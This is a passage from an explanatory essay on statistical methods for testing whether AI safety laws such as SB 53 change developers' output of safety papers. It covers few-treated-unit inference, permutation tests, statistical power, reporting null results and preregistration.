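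Shocks to a company also last. A lab that loses a research team this quarter will probably publish less for the next year, so four quarterly counts are not four independent pieces of evidence. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan showed how badly this can mislead researchers in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004). They took the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, picked a year and half the states at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law. Because the laws were fictitious, they should have found a significant effect about 5 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent level. They found one 67.5 percent of the time when they treated each woman as an independent observation, and about 44 percent of the time when they used state averages for each year.

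In simulations based on the state averages, the false results became more common with more years of data, rising from about 5 percent with two years to 49 percent with 21. Bertrand and colleagues found a simple remedy that works even with as few as ten states. The researcher averages each state's data from before the law and from after it, so that each state contributes a single change, and adjusts the test for the small number of states. For AI laws, that would reduce the quarterly counts to 20 numbers, one per developer. But half of the ten states had the fictitious law, and having few *covered* units causes a further problem.

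### Why the usual corrections fail

Most researchers deal with shared and lasting shocks by *clustering* their standard errors by developer. This allows any pattern of correlation within a developer but assumes independence between developers. It works well when there are many regulated and many unregulated developers.

With few covered developers, the standard error underestimates the noise. The regression fits the covered group's average exactly, then measures noise by how far each covered developer is from that average. If there is only one, the distance is zero, and the calculation treats that developer's output as if it never varied by chance. MacKinnon and Webb (2020) explain in *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* that the standard error in this case is often too small by a factor of five or more. With five covered developers, the distances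 are above zero but still too small, because the five helped to determine the average.

In *Inference with few treated units*, a review of the available methods, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a simple comparison with 100 untreated units and no true effect. The table shows how often a standard test at the 5 percent level still found an effect.

| Treated units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
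|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 84% | 35% | 22% | 16% | 15% |

These were favourable conditions, with well-behaved noise of the same size in both groups, and the error could be larger in real data.

The *wild cluster bootstrap* is a common alternative. It creates artificial datasets by randomly reversing the signs of each developer's residuals (the part of its output that the regression doesn't explain), then compares the real estimate with the artificial ones. MacKinnon and Webb show that with few treated clusters (here, regulated developers), the bootstrap almost never finds an effect if the residuals come from a regression that assumes the law had none, and finds one far too often if they come from a regression without that assumption. Their paper *The wild bootstrap for few (treated) clusters* (2018) proposes a modified version that can work very well, but it needs clusters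 of similar size, and AI developers differ in size.

A related test based on changing signs is simple enough to work through by hand. The researcher subtracts the comparison group's average change from each covered developer's change, which gives five separate estimates. If the law did nothing and chance gains and losses are equally likely, each estimate could as easily have had the opposite sign. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of signs. Even if all five developers gained, two of the patterns (all positive and all negative) give an average as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is

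$$\frac{2}{32} = 0.0625$$

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the law had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. With five covered developers, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the result cannot be significant however much their safety research increases. Six developers could produce a significant result, since the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/64, or about 0.03.

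### Learning about noise from the comparison developers

Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, start from the fact that adding comparison developers does not remove the covered developers' own noise from the estimate. But the comparison developers do show how much output varies without a law. In the invented example, the researcher would:

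1. calculate the change in each comparison developer's output and subtract their average change of 2, which leaves 15 residuals
2. draw five residuals at random, average them, and repeat this many times
3. count how often the average is at least 4 in either direction.

If that happens in 20 percent of the draws, the p-value is 0.20. In an example on state merit scholarships, Conley and Taber estimated an effect of about 0.08, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.19. Accounting for the small number of states that changed policy made the intervals substantially wider than the standard ones.

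Because the method uses one change per developer, it allows shocks to last any length of time. But it requires many comparison developers, and their noise must have the same distribution as the covered developers' noise. The second assumption looks badly wrong for AI safety papers. On the Future of Life Institute's list, the changes from 2024 to 2025 were +9 at Anthropic, −3 at OpenAI, −2 at Google DeepMind and −4 at Meta, a standard deviation of about 6. At the other five companies they were +1 at Alibaba and zero everywhere else, a standard deviation of about 0.4. If developers in the invented example varied like this, a researcher who used only the small companies to measure noise would conclude that the estimate of 4 was 17 standard errors from zero, when the correct figure would be about 1.5.

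Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Inference in Differences-in-Differences with Few Treated Groups and Heteroskedasticity*, correct for noise that depends on size. They assume that a developer's noise is a random draw $\xi_j$, which has the same distribution everywhere, multiplied by a spread that depends on observed characteristics $X_j$ such as research staff:

$$W_j = \xi_j \times \sigma(X_j)$$

The researcher uses the comparison developers to estimate how the spread of the residuals changes with developer size, then divides each residual by the spread expected for its developer and multiplies it by the spread expected for a covered developer. The rest of the procedure follows Conley and Taber. In studies of American states, the outcome is usually an average, and averages vary less in large states. Counts of papers tend to vary more at large developers, so the correction would tend to enlarge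 residuals from developers smaller than the covered one, rather than from larger ones as in the state studies.

The correction can handle moderate differences in size, but it also needs many comparison developers. If the largest of 15 comparison developers has 200 researchers and the covered developers have 1,000, the analyst has to extend the estimated relationship far beyond the data. A straight line and a curve could fit the small developers equally well and give very different answers for Google.

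These methods also usually treat developers as independent. A shock such as the restricted release of Mythos may affect several covered labs at once, in which case averaging over five of them removes less noise. Alvarez and colleagues point to *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (2020) for methods that allow some correlation between units.

Another approach is to test whether the gap between covered and uncovered developers moved more when the law arrived than it had in earlier periods. This doesn't assume that small companies vary like large ones, and it allows for shocks that hit all the covered labs. But with eight half-yearly observations before the law and one after, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or 0.11. A result significant at the 5% level would need at least 19 earlier periods, and the noise would have to stay the same throughout,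 which is hard to believe in a field that has grown so fast.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares the real estimate with those the researcher would have obtained if the law had covered other developers. The researcher picks another five of the 20, pretends that the law covered them, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this for every possible set of five. The number of sets is

$$\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$$

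The p-value is the share of sets, including the real one, whose estimate is at least as far from zero as the real estimate. For the p-value to be 0.05 or less, at most 775 sets can have estimates at least 4 from zero.

If the law covered only one of the 20 developers, there would be 20 possible assignments. The p-value calculation always includes the real one, so the p-value could never be below 1/20, or 0.05, however many extra papers the covered developer published. MacKinnon and Webb also describe a version that leaves out the real assignment. It could give a p-value of zero here, which would greatly overstate the evidence from a single company.

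Alvarez and colleagues recommend a version of Conley and Taber's method that is exactly a permutation test and therefore works with fewer comparison units. In their simulations with 30 comparison units, this version detected real effects more often than the three methods designed for several treated units.

With five of the 20 developers covered, the randomization test compares the actual assignment with the 15,503 other possible ones. The test is reliable if the law could equally well have covered any five developers, or if all 20 have the same kind of noise. But SB 53 covers developers because they are large. No version of the law would have covered five small start-ups and left out Google, so most of the other assignments correspond to laws that nobody would have passed. MacKinnon and Webb consider randomization tests inappropriate when assignment was not random.

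In MacKinnon and Webb's simulations with groups of different sizes, the test found false effects too often when the treated groups were small and too rarely when they were large. The test would therefore be cautious for a law on large developers if their estimates were more precise, as those of large groups were in the simulated data. With raw counts of papers, the error probably goes the other way, and the test would find false effects too often. MacKinnon and Webb get more reliable results by comparing t-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) instead of the estimates themselves, though this makes real effects somewhat harder to detect.

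A researcher could also permute coverage only among similar developers. If three uncovered developers are about as large as the five covered ones, there are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 0.02. This test is more believable, but if the law covers every large developer, the real assignment is the only one possible and the p-value is always 1.

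### How large an effect the study could detect

Suppose, as an invented figure, that developers' changes have a standard deviation of 6 papers in both groups. The standard error of the estimate is

$$6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{15}} \approx 3.1$$

The estimated effect of 4 papers has a standard error of 3.1, which gives a t-value of about 1.3. With 20 developers, a significant result needs a t-value of about 2.1, so chance could easily produce an estimate of 4.

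*Power* is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when there is a real one. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error:

$$2.8 \times 3.1 \approx 9$$

For the study to detect an effect reliably, the law would have to add about 9 papers a quarter at each covered developer, a 75% increase over the baseline of 12. If the true effect were 4 papers a quarter, the study would have only about a 25% chance of detecting it.

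Other policies have had much smaller effects, for example at most 10 percent for the EU carbon market and 20 percent for California's stem-cell funding. If an AI law raised safety research by 10 percent, or 1.4 papers, the study would detect the increase about 7 percent of the time, hardly more often than it would detect an effect that didn't exist. To detect it with 80 percent power, a researcher would need about 190 covered developers and three times as many comparison developers. Calel and Dechezleprêtre could look for an effect of that size because they had data on over 5,500 regulated firms.

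Low power also makes significant results misleading. With a standard error of 3.1, an estimate has to be at least 6.5 papers to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 papers, any significant increase that a study reports is more than four times the true effect.

If the covered developers share shocks, the estimate is less precise. A correlation of 0.25 between their changes would raise the standard error from 3.1 to 4.1 papers and the smallest detectable effect to more than 11 papers.

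### What raises power

Averaging over more periods helps if much of the noise is temporary. If all of it were independent from quarter to quarter, comparing the four quarters of 2026 with the eight quarters of 2023 and 2024 would reduce the smallest detectable effect from about 9 papers to about 4. But if half of the variance in developers' changes comes from lasting shifts, such as the loss of a team, the smallest detectable effect falls only to about 7. A longer baseline also gives any difference in trend between more and less exposed developers more time to distort the estimate.

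Less noisy outcomes help more predictably, since halving the standard deviation halves the smallest effect the study can detect. Consistent rules for dating and classifying papers reduce random error in the counts. Staff numbers probably vary less than paper counts, because a team of 50 still has 50 people in a quarter when it finishes no papers. However, developers rarely disclose staff numbers.

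Analyzing papers by topic can raise statistical power if the law affects only some topics, because the analysis can leave out those that add noise and little effect. In the invented example, covered developers gained 3 papers on the catastrophic risks that SB 53 lists, relative to the other developers. If changes on those topics have a standard deviation of 2.5, the t-value is 2.3, which is significant. The effect on all safety papers was larger but not significant.

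Dividing the same research into more rows does not add information. There are still only five regulated developers if their research is split into six topics or into monthly counts, or if their subsidiaries are entered separately. Counting the same five companies again under the New York and Illinois laws does not produce 15 independent cases. Adding comparison developers helps only a little, because even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 3.1 to 2.7.

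Standard errors that are too small can make a test seem more powerful than it is. When Bertrand and colleagues added a 2 percent effect to wage data in simulations, the standard test detected it 28 percent of the time with two years of data and 66 percent of the time with 21. But with 21 years of data, the test also found an effect in 49 percent of cases where there was none. In a separate simulation with lasting shocks, a test with the correct standard errors detected the 2 percent effect only 32.5 percent of the time.

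### Reporting a null result

A study of SB 53 will quite likely find no significant effect, and the worst way to report this would be to write that the law had no effect on safety research. In the invented example, the 95 percent confidence interval is

$$4 \pm 2.1 \times 3.1 = -2.5 \text{ to } 10.5$$

The data are compatible with the law having slightly reduced safety research or nearly doubled it. They are some evidence against an increase of 12 papers, which would be a doubling from the baseline, but are too imprecise to distinguish a 10 percent effect from zero.

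The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the covered developers' output could have grown by up to 2 papers more or less than the others' even without the law, the range widens to roughly −4.5 to 12.5, and even a doubling of output is possible. A researcher should report both ranges, along with the smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting.

A null result is informative when its confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter. Suppose legislators would consider a law worthwhile if it added at least 3 papers per developer. An estimate of zero with an interval from −1 to 1 would be good evidence that the law fell short of that. If the interval ran from −6.5 to 6.5, the estimate would still be statistically insignificant, but the law could plausibly have added more than 3 papers.

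Alvarez and colleagues advise choosing methods by how believable their assumptions are, and suggest that researchers can report the p-values from all the reasonable ones. Using the largest p-value is cautious, because it limits false positives as long as at least one of the methods is valid. But this rule is useless if one of the methods can never find a significant effect. With five covered developers, the sign-change test can't reach significance at the 5 percent level, so including it would guarantee a null result.

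### What to register before 2027 and 2028

To avoid choosing methods after seeing the results, a researcher can register a plan in a public, dated archive. For the New York and Illinois duties, the plan should be public before 1 January 2027. It should state:

- which developers count as covered, which as comparisons, and how the researcher will treat doubtful cases and companies that merge or cross a threshold
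- the definition of a safety paper, the list of excluded documents, and who will classify the papers
- the baseline period and the dates when data collection ends
- whether the main estimate is in papers or in percent
- the main statistical test, any others, and the smallest effect that would matter
- which events would justify leaving out a company or a topic.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but researchers can still write their plan for studying it before anyone counts that year's papers, and they should disclose which data they have already seen. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which leaves time for a better design. Researchers could spend 2027 collecting staff numbers and job advertisements, and save copies of developers' websites and safety frameworks before the companies revise them.

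The researcher should also test the whole procedure on data from before the laws, as Bertrand and colleagues did with wages. If fictitious laws on the largest developers in 2022 or 2023 produce "significant" effects much more than 5 percent of the time, the test is unreliable, and the researcher can replace it before the real data arrive. The old data also show how much developers' output varies. If the standard deviation is 6 papers or more, a count of papers from five companies can detect only a very large effect. The researcher will know this before 2028 and can use staff records or interviews instead.
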